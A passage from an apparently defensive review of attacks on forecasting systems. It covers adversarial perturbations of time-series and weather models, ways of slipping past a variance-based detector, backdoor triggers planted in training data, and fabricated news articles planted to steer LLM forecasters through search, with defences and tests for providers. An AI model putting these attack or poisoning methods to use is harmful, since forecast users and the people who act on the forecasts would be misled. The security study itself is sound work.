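Much of the difference probably arises because the selected minutes were harder to forecast even without tampering. On one household's data, tripling the FGSM budget raised the error from 0.253 to 0.297 in the selected minutes, and from 0.117 to 0.237 for the attack that ignored the interval. If tampering had caused most of the 0.253, the larger budget should have added more. Measuring the error in the same minutes without tampering would show whether this explanation is right.

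INTARG also leaves the input clean whenever it isn't attacking, which seems to restore readings it falsified a minute earlier. So neither study tests the cold-storage company's problem, which is to commit to one false value without knowing the future.

### Attacking one series through another

Some forecasters use each of several related series to help predict the others. If the retailer sent separate totals for ten districts, for example, tampering with meters in one district could change the forecast for another.

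Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, gave the first full account of such indirect attacks. They attacked DeepVAR, a probabilistic forecaster, on groups of ten series. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat z\mid x+\delta]-t\,\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_{\text{target}}=0,\quad |\delta_{i,h}|\le\eta,\quad \#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\}\le\kappa,$$

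where $\hat z$ is the forecast of the target series and $t$ is the value the attacker wants. The constraints forbid any change to the target series, limit each change to $\eta$, and allow changes to at most $\kappa$ of the other series.

Checking every combination of series would take too long, so the researchers used two shortcuts. The "deterministic" attack runs projected gradient descent on all the other series and keeps only the changes to the $\kappa$ series it altered most. The "probabilistic" attack learns how likely it should be to alter each series, and by how much, then samples the changes. It meets the limit of $\kappa$ series only on average, which gives it a slight advantage.

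They also tested two defences. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting forecasts. Mini-max training alternates between improving a simulated attacker and training the forecaster on data the attacker has altered. The table gives the results for electricity as weighted quantile loss, which measures the error of a probabilistic forecast relative to the size of the series.

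| Other series altered | Deterministic, no defence | Probabilistic, no defence | Probabilistic, smoothing | Probabilistic, mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Altering a single other series raised the loss by 20 or 50 per cent, depending on the attack. Road traffic forecasts were harder to attack. The deterministic attack slightly improved them when it altered one or three series, and worsened them only when it altered five or more.

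Mini-max training helped against attacks on many series, but when only one or three series were altered, the defended model did worse than the undefended one. This is a problem for providers because an attacker is more likely to control one series than nine. The figures are also erratic, with smoothing doing worse against one altered series than against three, so some of these attacks were probably far from the worst case.

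Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $G$ and $G_\delta$ are the smoothed forecast's cumulative probabilities before and after an attack on $d$ series, then

$$\sup_r|G(r)-G_\delta(r)|\le\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_F,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise and $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the guarantee is empty unless the right-hand side is below 1. With ten series and an attacker who lowers 24 readings by 1 MWh each, $\sigma$ would have to exceed 15 MWh. The retailer's totals have a standard deviation of only 8, so noise on that scale would bury the pattern the model is supposed to forecast.

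An attack designed to mislead the forecast for one series doesn't automatically mislead forecasts for the others. Liu, Park and colleagues altered one series to mislead a forecaster that saw only that series, then gave the altered series to DeepVAR. The loss for the target series rose a third as much as it did under an attack designed for DeepVAR. Later researchers have applied the indirect approach to hidden triggers in training data, choosing which series to alter by how strongly each influences the target.

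### False weather

The weather company that supplies the retailer's temperature forecast depends on instruments that other organisations run, and an error in their readings would reach all of the weather company's customers at once.

Before a weather model uses these measurements, a step called data assimilation combines them with a recent short-range forecast to estimate conditions at every point on a global grid. The difference between the short-range forecast and the final estimate is called the background error. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked Google's GenCast, which takes two successive grids and forecasts the next one, 12 hours later. GenCast is a diffusion model, meaning it starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible forecast remains. It then uses that forecast as input to predict the following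 12 hours.

Each forecast takes 40 denoising steps, too many to calculate a gradient through. The attack therefore approximates the process with two steps, one starting from a randomly chosen high noise level and one from a lower level. It calculates the gradient through these two steps and adjusts the two input grids, repeating this 50 times with new random noise. Using the single step from earlier attacks instead cut the attack's effect by 28 to 66 per cent.

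#### How small the changes are

In the experiment, the attack changes the whole grid, about five million values at each of the two times, by small amounts that average zero. According to the abstract, it changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, but that percentage describes the size of the changes, which the researchers compare with the influence of one satellite among roughly a hundred.

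They set the upper limit at a noise increase of 0.25 per cent of the background error's standard deviation. If that means the total noise grows by 0.25 per cent, the added changes are about 7 per cent as large as the background error, because independent errors combine through their squares: $\sqrt{1.0025^2-1}\approx0.07$. The detection results fit this reading better than the literal one, in which the changes would be 0.25 per cent as large. For a background error of 1°C, the typical change would be 0.07°C on the first reading and 0.0025°C on the second. Both are far too small for a meteorologist to notice.

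Such small changes can matter because the attacker coordinates so many of them. In the linear case, a chosen change to $n$ values can have up to $\sqrt n$ times the effect of random noise of the same size, or about 2,200 times for five million values.

#### Fabricating and hiding events

The researchers picked 100 large towns and cities, chose a date in 2022 for each, and tried to make GenCast forecast extreme weather there two days ahead. On average, they had to increase the noise by about 0.08 per cent to produce a forecast of extreme heat or wind, and by less than 0.05 per cent for extreme rain. With the full 0.25 per cent increase, the attack added 24.6°C to the forecast temperature, 111 km/h to the wind speed or 221 mm to the 12-hour rainfall.

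The attack also hid three real events, starting two and a half days before each peak. The altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 had the storm drop its rain over the ocean and fade before reaching land. For Hurricane Katrina, the attack moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. For the European heatwave of 2006, it overshot and produced a forecast of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, so cold for summer that someone would surely have questioned it.

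#### Would a perfect detector notice?

Imgrund and colleagues imagined a defender who knows the exact variance of the natural error and checks whether the grid has more variance than that. This test caught about 3 per cent of the attacks that fabricated wind or heat and 0.2 per cent of those that fabricated rain. It caught over 99.9 per cent of attacks by an older method that needs larger changes.

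The 3 per cent depends heavily on how many false alarms the defender accepts. If the total noise grows by 0.08 per cent, its variance grows by 0.16 per cent. The measured variance of five million independent values would fluctuate by only about 0.06 per cent, so a defender who accepted a false alarm in one check out of twenty would catch most of these attacks. The test is weaker on real data, because errors at neighbouring points are related and nobody knows their variance exactly. But a defender who suspected a fabricated hurricane could also compute the attack and look for its pattern in the data, which might reveal changes too small to affect the variance noticeably.

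#### Could anyone do this?

The attack requires the model's parameters. That's realistic for now, since the developers of many leading weather models publish them. Imgrund and colleagues point out that without the parameters, an attacker who could test only one change per 12-hour forecast would need about 500 days to make 1,000 queries.

Access to the data is a bigger problem for the attacker. A satellite operator can falsify what its own satellite measures, but the attack requires a particular pattern of changes in the grid that assimilation produces when it combines those measurements with data from other sources. Imgrund and colleagues didn't simulate assimilation. They argue that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every point about twice a day and that their noise limit is conservative. This supports their claim that an attacker could make large enough changes, but not that the attacker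 could produce the right pattern. The attacker would also need to know the rest of the grid before tampering. Forecasters issue new predictions at every step, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until somebody acted on it.

A government that operates several satellites comes closest to meeting these requirements. An electricity customer who wants a false temperature forecast could not meet them. The study is good evidence that GenCast is extremely sensitive to deliberately chosen changes in its input, but much weaker evidence that anyone could make those changes.

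It also doesn't show how much of the sensitivity comes from the model and how much from the atmosphere, where small disturbances can grow. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) draws this distinction and looks for physically plausible changes instead of ones that exploit flaws in a model. Running Imgrund and colleagues' altered grids through a physics-based simulation would help to separate the two sources. Forecasters could run the same check whenever an AI model predicts extreme weather, but this wouldn't reveal a storm that an attack had hidden from the forecast, because nothing would prompt the check.

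#### Changing only the temperature

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, a weather model with 20 variables, by changing only one of them. Their method, WAAPO, can also restrict the changes to one region, and it penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. The goal was to make a 24-hour forecast resemble conditions four days later.

Changing only the surface temperature worked about as well as changing everything. When the researchers also restricted the changes to a rectangle over South America, they altered the forecast there but couldn't produce the temperatures they wanted, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions.

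Arif and colleagues describe the changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet is known to tolerate. In total, the changes were 57 per cent as large as the noise for the global attack and 11 per cent for the regional one. However, the noise covers all 20 variables everywhere, while the regional attack alters about 0.3 per cent of the values. Where values are altered, the typical change is about 2.5 times the size of the noise for the global attack and about twice for the regional one. That is 0.6 to 0.8 of a standard deviation, which for temperature would be many degrees because the grid stretches from the poles to the tropics. A station that reported such an error would stand out from its neighbours, so these attacks are much less stealthy than the ones on GenCast.

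### Teaching the model a hidden trigger

A backdoor is the most targeted way to poison a model that retrains on customers' uploads. The attacker uploads examples in which a short pattern, the trigger, always comes before an outcome the attacker has chosen. A model trained on these examples predicts that outcome when the trigger appears in an input window and forecasts normally otherwise.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, planted the first backdoor in forecasters of this kind by changing only the training data. Their attack

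1. trains an ordinary forecaster and finds the moments where it does worst, which turned out to be the easiest to poison;
2. inserts a trigger of four time steps at each of those moments, followed by seven steps of the outcome the attacker wants;
3. adjusts the triggers with a second neural network, which takes the preceding values as input, so that each trigger blends in and the attacker can compute it in real time.

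The attack targeted 3 per cent of the time steps in 30 per cent of the series. It altered eleven steps for each one it targeted, so if none of the altered steps overlapped, it would change about a third of the steps in those series and about 10 per cent of the whole dataset.

On road-traffic data, three forecasters trained on the poisoned series produced forecasts that were 17.5 away from the attacker's pattern on average when the trigger was present. Their average error on clean data rose only from 17.3 to 18.2, so routine accuracy checks would probably not reveal the backdoor. The distance from the attacker's pattern was 22.0 with a random trigger and 35.6 with untampered models and data. The random trigger produced most of the attack's effect on two of the three forecasters but had no effect on TimesNet.

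These forecasts covered only 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacked forecasts of up to 720 steps and found that BackTime hardly steers long forecasts. Its own attack places the trigger in series that strongly influence the target, at the delay where the influence is greatest. Averaged over all tests, the resulting forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by 0.29, against 0.67 for BackTime, and the attack worked with only 1 per cent of the training samples poisoned. But the attacker must run the training, so the attack applies to a provider that outsources training or deploys a stranger's model, but not to one that only accepts uploads. Of the defences tested, only further training on half of the original data removed the backdoor almost completely.

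The cold-storage company would struggle to plant a backdoor through its meters, because the training data have to contain both the trigger and the outcome, and the company can shift the retailer's totals by only two per cent. An attacker with their own account at the service can upload invented series without that limit. Both studies trained ordinary forecasters on a single dataset, so they don't show how well a backdoor would work in a foundation model that learns from thousands of customers. The risk is clearer when a provider fine-tunes a separate model on a small group's data.

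### Tests for each route

A provider can try all of these on its own systems with historical data. For the first three, it should base the size of the changes on what a real attacker could do.

| Route | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A meter or other live feed | Replay several weeks of queries in order, with one false value per reading, chosen using only the data available at that hour | The clean error at the same hours, and the same number of changes at random hours |
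| Several series forecast together | Leave the target series alone and alter each of the others in turn, then the most harmful pairs | A forecast made from the target series alone |
| Weather or other shared data | Shift the temperature forecast by a plausible error over a whole region, in each direction | The forecast and the purchase based on a second supplier's data |
| Retraining on uploads | Retrain one copy with a few accounts' planted triggers and one without, at several levels of poisoning | Both copies, on clean windows and on windows containing the trigger |
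| A model from outside | Check that the file matches the developer's official copy, then train a second copy further on trusted data | The two copies' forecasts on the same recent queries |

The last two tests won't reveal a trigger that somebody else has already planted. A provider that plants its own trigger learns only how easily its training process picks one up. If the provider records which accounts supplied each batch of training data, it can at least remove a suspect's uploads and retrain.

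## Planting false news for language-model forecasters

The electricity retailer's question about whether the nuclear reactor will restart before 1 March involves no meter data. The language-model forecaster searches the news to estimate the probability, so anyone who can get an article into its search results may be able to change its answer. For example, a trader holding contracts that gain value when power prices rise could publish a false report that inspectors have found new damage at the plant. The trader would not need an account with the forecasting service, or need to know which model it runs or what it searches for, because the forecaster fetches the article itself.

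*One Fabrication Is Enough* reports that the commercial search services behind these forecasters index paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and little-known sites as well as established newspapers. False announcements have fooled people too. The study cites a fake takeover offer that lifted Avon's share price by 20 per cent in 2015, and a fake Walmart press release that raised the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30 per cent in 2021.

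Turning off search would remove the risk but make the forecasts worse. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Searching the news cut the system's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 on a set of prediction-market questions. Buyers also have good reason to act on such forecasts. The group that runs ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasters, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems now probably match people with exceptional forecasting records.

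### Retrieving the article and following it

A planted article works only if the search retrieves it and the model then changes its forecast because of it. Researchers test the model's response by giving it the article directly, which produces a high success rate because success doesn't depend on the search. To test retrieval, they add the article to an archive of genuine news and let the system search as usual.

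Let $e$ be the exposure, the share of forecasts for which the search returns the false article. Let $r$ be the reversal rate when it does, and $f$ the reversal rate when it doesn't, which is the noise floor. The end-to-end reversal rate is

$$R=e\,r+(1-e)\,f,$$

and the article itself accounts for $e\,(r-f)$ of it. Suppose the search finds the article one time in ten, the model then reverses 80 per cent of the forecasts that opposed the attacker, and 20 per cent would reverse anyway. The end-to-end rate is 26 per cent, but the article accounts for only 6 points of that. A provider that reported the 80 per cent would greatly overstate the danger, and one that reported the 26 per cent without its floor would still overstate it.

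### A test with small models and 17.4 million articles

*The Corroboration Illusion* tested both stages together. It used 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes and an archive of 17.4 million news articles that a web crawler had saved between June 2024 and September 2025. For each question, the forecaster could retrieve only articles the crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date. The cutoff used the crawler's dates because publishers' dates are unreliable. The publishers' dates in this archive ranged from 1995 to 2029.

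The forecasters used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. With one of these models, a single fabricated article moved 56 per cent of the forecasts that had started below 0.5 to above it. Three articles moved 70 per cent and ten moved 89 per cent. These are end-to-end rates, since the fabricated articles had to compete with everything else in the archive.

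No placebo used only one article. A single balanced article would probably have moved between 12 per cent of forecasts (the noise floor) and 30 per cent (the five-article placebo), so the false content of the fabricated article accounts for roughly 26 to 44 of the 56 percentage points.

The search returned the fabricated articles 84 per cent of the time. The model then rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, giving the fabricated articles an average of 5.8, against 3.4 for genuine ones. The rating measures relevance, not accuracy, so an invented report about the reactor can score highly.

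The publisher's name made almost no difference. Five fabricated articles raised the forecast probability by an average of 0.215 when they were attributed to major news agencies and 0.212 when they were attributed to obscure websites. A provider therefore can't assume that the model will discount obscure sources.

Telling the model to be careful didn't protect it either. One version of the forecaster had instructions to rely on how often such events usually happen and to treat single-source reports sceptically. It also kept only the five most relevant articles instead of ten. It was more accurate on genuine news, with a Brier score of 0.184 instead of 0.250, but five fabricated articles reversed 77 per cent of its forecasts, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary version. The stricter selection had mostly removed genuine news. On average, this version kept 3.7 fabricated articles out of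 at most five articles in total, while the ordinary version kept 4.1 out of at most ten.

These were weak forecasters to begin with. The ordinary version scored 0.250, the same as answering 0.5 to every question, and did better without any news, scoring 0.159. It tended to treat any coverage of an event as a sign that the event would happen. A better model might weigh a false article more sensibly against the rest of its evidence.

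### What leading models do with a false article

*One Fabrication Is Enough* tested planted false news on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, another model wrote one article about an invented event, and the researchers searched the web to make sure no such event had been reported.

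In the forced-reading test, the model received five passages with the fabricated one at the top. This reversed 82 per cent of the opposing stock forecasts and 74 per cent of the opposing prediction-market forecasts, against floors of 17 and 5 per cent. The more capable models were no less susceptible than the small ones. The reversal rate for stock forecasts ranged from 75 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97 per cent for Grok 4.20. Reversal rates also varied by topic, at 88 per cent for politics, 83 per cent for economic releases and 51 per cent for sports.

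A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect of the fabricated one on the prediction-market questions, as it did on stocks. The genuine article moved 17 per cent of forecasts across 0.5, while the fabricated one moved 52 per cent.

The researchers also showed the passages to four of the models one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated passages, but also 46 per cent of the genuine ones. If one passage in a hundred were fabricated, only about 2 per cent of the flagged passages would be fabricated. Recent events are missing from a model's training data whether or not they happened, so the model has little to check them against. The models could detect some difference between fabricated and genuine passages, since they picked the fabricated one 94 per cent of the time when told that exactly one in five was false,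 but a forecaster in actual use wouldn't be given that hint.

In 95 per cent of the attacked forecasts from a single search, the model's written explanation gave the invented event as the reason, and only 6 per cent included any doubt about whether it was real.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) placed one misleading article in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter forecaster for each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81 per cent of cases. In 15 per cent it mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence, and in only 2.5 per cent did it adopt the evidence without mentioning it. This openness is useful to a buyer who reads the explanation. If the retailer reads that the reactor forecast depends on newly discovered damage, it can ring the plant's operator or check with the regulator, but a program that receives only the probability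 cannot make those checks.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, some forecasting models received two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. Most of their explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction of the forecast. One model received an article saying that Texas Instruments had won a huge supply contract and another saying that it faced a huge lawsuit. The model predicted a 4 per cent rise in the share price when the contract article came first and a 6.5 per cent fall when the lawsuit article did.

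### When the system does its own searching

The same study rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions. One is the AIA Forecaster, whose designers include Bradly Stadie, a co-author of the attack study. In the rebuilt version, ten agents each search up to six times and make a forecast, and a supervisor then looks into their disagreements. The other is xAI's Grok system. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, xAI simply gave its model search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them.

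On 60 stock questions, a system that searched once retrieved the fabricated article in 17 per cent of runs. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster retrieved it in 88 per cent and the rebuilt Grok system in 90 per cent. Their agents search many times in different words, which makes them good at finding genuine news but also more likely to find a fabricated article that a single query would miss.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the reversal rate when the researchers forced the system to read the article. The second is the end-to-end rate when the system did its own searching. The floor is the reversal rate for single searches that didn't return the article, pooled across the three prediction-market topics.

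| Questions | Single search | Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | Rebuilt Grok system | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 80% / 33% | 54% / 33% | 93% / 41% | 20% |
| Sports | 51% / 16% | 31% / 22% | 33% / 26% | 5% |
| Politics | 88% / 31% | 63% / 63% | 77% / 74% | 5% |
| Economic releases | 83% / 30% | 62% / 46% | 69% / 57% | 5% |

On stocks, the single search and the AIA Forecaster both have a reversal rate of 33 per cent, but for different reasons. When the single search found the article, 76 per cent of opposing forecasts reversed. The formula then gives $0.17\times0.76+0.83\times0.20\approx0.30$, close to the measured rate. The article accounts for only about 10 points of that, and noise accounts for the rest. The study gives no floor for the AIA Forecaster, but averaging should make its forecasts steadier. A simpler system that took the median of eight forecasts had a floor of 9 per cent.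 If the AIA Forecaster's floor is similar, the article accounts for most of its 33 per cent.

The result was clearest on political questions. The rebuilt systems found the article almost every time, and it reversed about two-thirds to three-quarters of the opposing forecasts, compared with a floor of about 5 per cent. The retailer's reactor question is probably more like these than like a question about a football match, since it depends on official announcements.

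The Grok system's 90 per cent retrieval rate, combined with the 93 per cent from forced reading, would imply an end-to-end rate of about 85 per cent on stocks, but the researchers measured 41 per cent. The likely reason is that they counted a run as exposed if even one of its eight forecasts had drawn on the article, while forced reading put the article at the top of the first search result for all eight. A tester should record how many of a system's agents read the article as well as whether any did.

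The choice of model mattered more than the choice of system. Under forced reading, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54 per cent of opposing stock forecasts when it used the three cheaper models and 96 per cent when it used Grok 4.20. So a provider that swaps in a new model needs to repeat the test even if nothing else has changed.

In 29 per cent of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor flagged in its notes that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 forced-reading runs. A rule that gives less weight to single-source events might make use of these flags, though the researchers haven't tried one.

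A lot of real coverage offers some protection against fabricated articles. On questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, a single search returned the fabricated article only 5 per cent of the time, because so many real price reports ranked above it. Longer-range forecasts were also less vulnerable. A fabricated article reversed 72 per cent of stock forecasts for the next 7 days, but 54 per cent of those for the next 30 days.

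### Why average accuracy hardly moved

A little arithmetic explains why the fabricated articles left the overall accuracy of the stock forecasts almost unchanged. Let $a$ be the chance that the attacker's direction turns out to be right, and $q$ the chance that the forecast follows it. The forecast is right if it follows a correct attacker or opposes a mistaken one, so

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,q+(1-a)(1-q).$$

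If $a$ is one half, this is one half for any $q$. In the stock test, the attacker was right 52 per cent of the time and the forecasts followed the attacker about 86 per cent of the time, which gives an accuracy of 52 per cent.

The pattern held on stock questions from ForecastBench, which the researchers hadn't written. Overall accuracy went from 55 to 56 per cent, but accuracy fell from 51 to 27 per cent when the fabricated article pointed to the wrong answer and rose from 59 to 88 per cent when it pointed to the right one.

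This depends on stock returns being nearly impossible to predict, which leaves the forecaster little accuracy to lose. On questions it usually gets right, an attacker who guesses at random would drag its accuracy down towards 50 per cent. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, where few of the events happened, five fabricated articles arguing for "yes" worsened the ordinary forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451. A provider would eventually notice a change like that if someone attacked hundreds of questions, but not if someone attacked only the question about the reactor.

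### Defences and their cost on ordinary days

The simplest defence is a list of allowed sources. *The Corroboration Illusion* restricted the search to the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in the archive. Articles from unknown sites then had no effect distinguishable from noise, and forecasts on genuine news stayed as accurate. A second defence removed text that was unusually predictable to a language model, as machine-written text often is. It caught every fabricated article in the first test but also discarded 5 per cent of genuine ones.

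*Passage filtering* uses the model to check whether each retrieved passage is fabricated and removes those the model flags. *Partitioned retrieval* divides the archive into parts, makes one forecast from each and reports the median. With eight parts, a single false article can affect only one of eight forecasts, so it can barely move the median.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* tested these two on stock questions, separately and together. The last two columns show results for days without an attack. A decision means reading the forecast as a rise, a fall or a change too small to act on. The final column shows how many decisions changed when the researchers reran the undefended system.

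| Defence | Reversal without it | Reversal with it | Decisions changed, no attack | Decisions changed by a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage filtering | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |
| Both | 20% | 11% | 29% | 9% |

The first two rows compare results when the forecaster was given the article directly. In the last row, the system did its own search, so there was less of an effect to remove, and 11 per cent is about what noise alone would produce.

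The filter discards a lot of genuine news because the models are so bad at telling it from invented news. On its own, the filter removed 99.7 per cent of the fabricated articles but also 34 per cent of the genuine passages. The two defences together discarded 39 per cent of the genuine news and changed 29 per cent of decisions, about 20 points more than chance. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 per cent, and each forecast took 48 calls to the model instead of one. Accuracy did not fall measurably, but the test could not have detected a drop of a few points. If the retailer's forecaster ignored two-fifths of the real news about the reactor, it could easily miss the announcement that matters.

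Partitioning may reduce accuracy less for some systems. *The Corroboration Illusion* tested a version that makes a separate forecast from each article and takes the median. This improved the small forecaster's Brier score on genuine news from 0.250 to 0.222, because the forecaster no longer became more confident with every extra article. With one fabricated article, the reversal rate fell to 18 per cent, near the noise floor.

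The researchers in both studies then adapted their attacks to each defence, and every defence failed against at least one of the new versions. The source list stopped working altogether. It can protect a forecaster only if the provider verifies who published an article, for example through signed feeds. The combination of filtering and partitioning was the hardest to defeat. The strongest attack on it reversed 18 per cent of opposing forecasts, compared with a floor of 9 per cent. That met the researchers' preset criterion for failure, but the test had only 42 questions, so the difference from the floor could be due to chance.

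Many providers couldn't use the combination anyway, because partitioning requires control of the archive. A provider whose system searches the open web through somebody else's search engine can't divide the web into parts, so it can use only the filter of the two defences in the table.

### Frozen archives and rebuilt systems

Nobody has published a test of this kind on a live forecasting service. *One Fabrication Is Enough* used fixed archives of about 2,900 to 4,500 passages, where a false article competes with few others. Real search engines have their own ranking methods, which may place an unknown site far down the results, and they may take days to index it. The 84 per cent retrieval rate from 17.4 million articles suggests that a large archive alone doesn't protect a forecaster, but that system's search was simpler than a commercial one.

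The rebuilt systems differ from the originals in ways that could affect the results. Alur and colleagues describe searching "high-quality news sources", which might have excluded some planted articles. xAI's system can also search X, where posts might support a false story or quickly deny it. The results show that a design with many searching agents is vulnerable to planted news, but not how often anyone could mislead Bridgewater's or xAI's own service.

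The researchers chose not to run a live test because it would have meant publishing false financial news. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It gives AI agents an artificial internet of thousands of linked articles, each labelled for accuracy, and puts one plausible false article at the top of the search results. It records what the agents search for and read. It tests general web agents, so it would need forecasting questions to test forecasters.

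A provider can test its model more directly by running a private copy of its service with live news and inserting a fabricated article into the search results before the model sees them. The public never sees the article, and the model reads it alongside that day's real coverage. The test would not show whether the outside search engine would have returned the article.

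## Changing the wording of a question

A customer who can't change what a forecasting model reads can still test the model by changing the question. Suppose the electricity retailer asks whether the reactor will be running again before 1 March and then, in a separate session, whether it will stay shut until then. The two probabilities should add up to 1. If they add up to 1.1, the retailer knows that at least one of them is wrong, even though nobody can tell which yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this kind of test for predictions that nobody can check against the outcome yet.

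### Rules that probabilities must obey

The table shows five consistency checks. $F(A)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to event $A$. In every check, $A$ is "the reactor is running again before 1 March". The tester asks each question in its own session so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

| Check | Rule | Other questions to ask | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(A)+F(\text{not }A)=1$ | Will the reactor stay shut until at least 1 March? | 0.5 and 0.6 |
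| Paraphrase | $F(A)=F(A')$ | Will the reactor return to operation by the end of February? | 0.5 and 0.65 |
| Implication | $F(A)\le F(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | Will it be running again before 1 April? | 0.6 and 0.55 |
| Conjunction | $F(A)+F(B)-1\le F(A\text{ and }B)\le\min(F(A),F(B))$ | Will power cost less than €70 on average in March? Will both happen? | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45 |
| Conditional | $F(B)\,F(A\text{ given }B)=F(A\text{ and }B)$ | Will the regulator approve the repairs by 1 February? If it does, will the reactor be running before 1 March? Will both happen? | 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5 |

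### The profit a bettor could lock in

To compare failures of different rules, a tester needs a common unit. One option is the profit a bettor could guarantee if the forecaster had to trade at its own probabilities. If it gives 0.5 to the reactor restarting in time and 0.6 to it not doing so, the bettor could sell it a €1 contract on each outcome. The bettor would collect €1.10, pay out €1 whatever happened, and keep 10 cents.

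The answers 0.9 and 0.2 would also yield 10 cents, but they are more seriously inconsistent because they imply chances of 0.1 and 0.2 for a continued shutdown, and one is double the other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a market in which prices move as people trade. A bettor who moves an event's price from $p$ to $r$ gains $\ln(r/p)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. Either gain can be negative.

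Let $p$ be the forecaster's probability for the event and $q$ its probability for the opposite. The bettor moves the two prices to $r$ and $1-r$, which add up to 1, and gains

$$\ln\frac{r^2}{p(1-q)}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \ln\frac{(1-r)^2}{(1-p)q}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The guaranteed profit is largest when $r$ makes these equal. It is then

$$V=-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\Big).$$

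When the answers are consistent ($q=1-p$), the bracket equals 1 and the profit is zero. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the bracket is $\sqrt{0.2}+\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.995$ and the profit is about 0.01. For 0.9 and 0.2, the bracket is $\sqrt{0.72}+\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.990$ and the profit is about 0.02, twice as much, although both pairs sum to 1.1.

Noise makes some inconsistency unavoidable, so Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure only if the profit is at least 0.01.

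### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on ten checks: the five above and five that combine similar rules. Most of the models answered 5,000 sets of related questions, 500 for each check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on more than half of the question sets for negation and paraphrase.

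The researchers also knew how the underlying events had turned out, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. Across forecasters, the correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The conditional check had the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The correlation for the negation check was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more badly tended to be slightly more accurate. More capable models tend to do better on every measure, which explains part of the correlation.

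Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them consistent. They asked it related questions and replaced its answers with the bettor's prices. For the answers 0.5 and 0.6, this gives the event a probability of 0.45. The method made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used to adjust its answers, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

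That method corrects answers after the model has given them. Training the model itself can also make it more consistent with one rule and less consistent with another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions, rewarding it for accuracy and calibration. On questions about events up to 2028, the arbitrage profit fell by 15 per cent overall and by 75 per cent for conjunctions, but rose by 46 per cent for negation. An overall score alone would have hidden the rise for negation, so a tester should report each check separately.

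### Results on current models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events the next day, such as a rise of more than one standard deviation. They measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit per euro staked at fixed prices, which would be 0.05 for both pairs of answers above. This profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make all the answers consistent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability.

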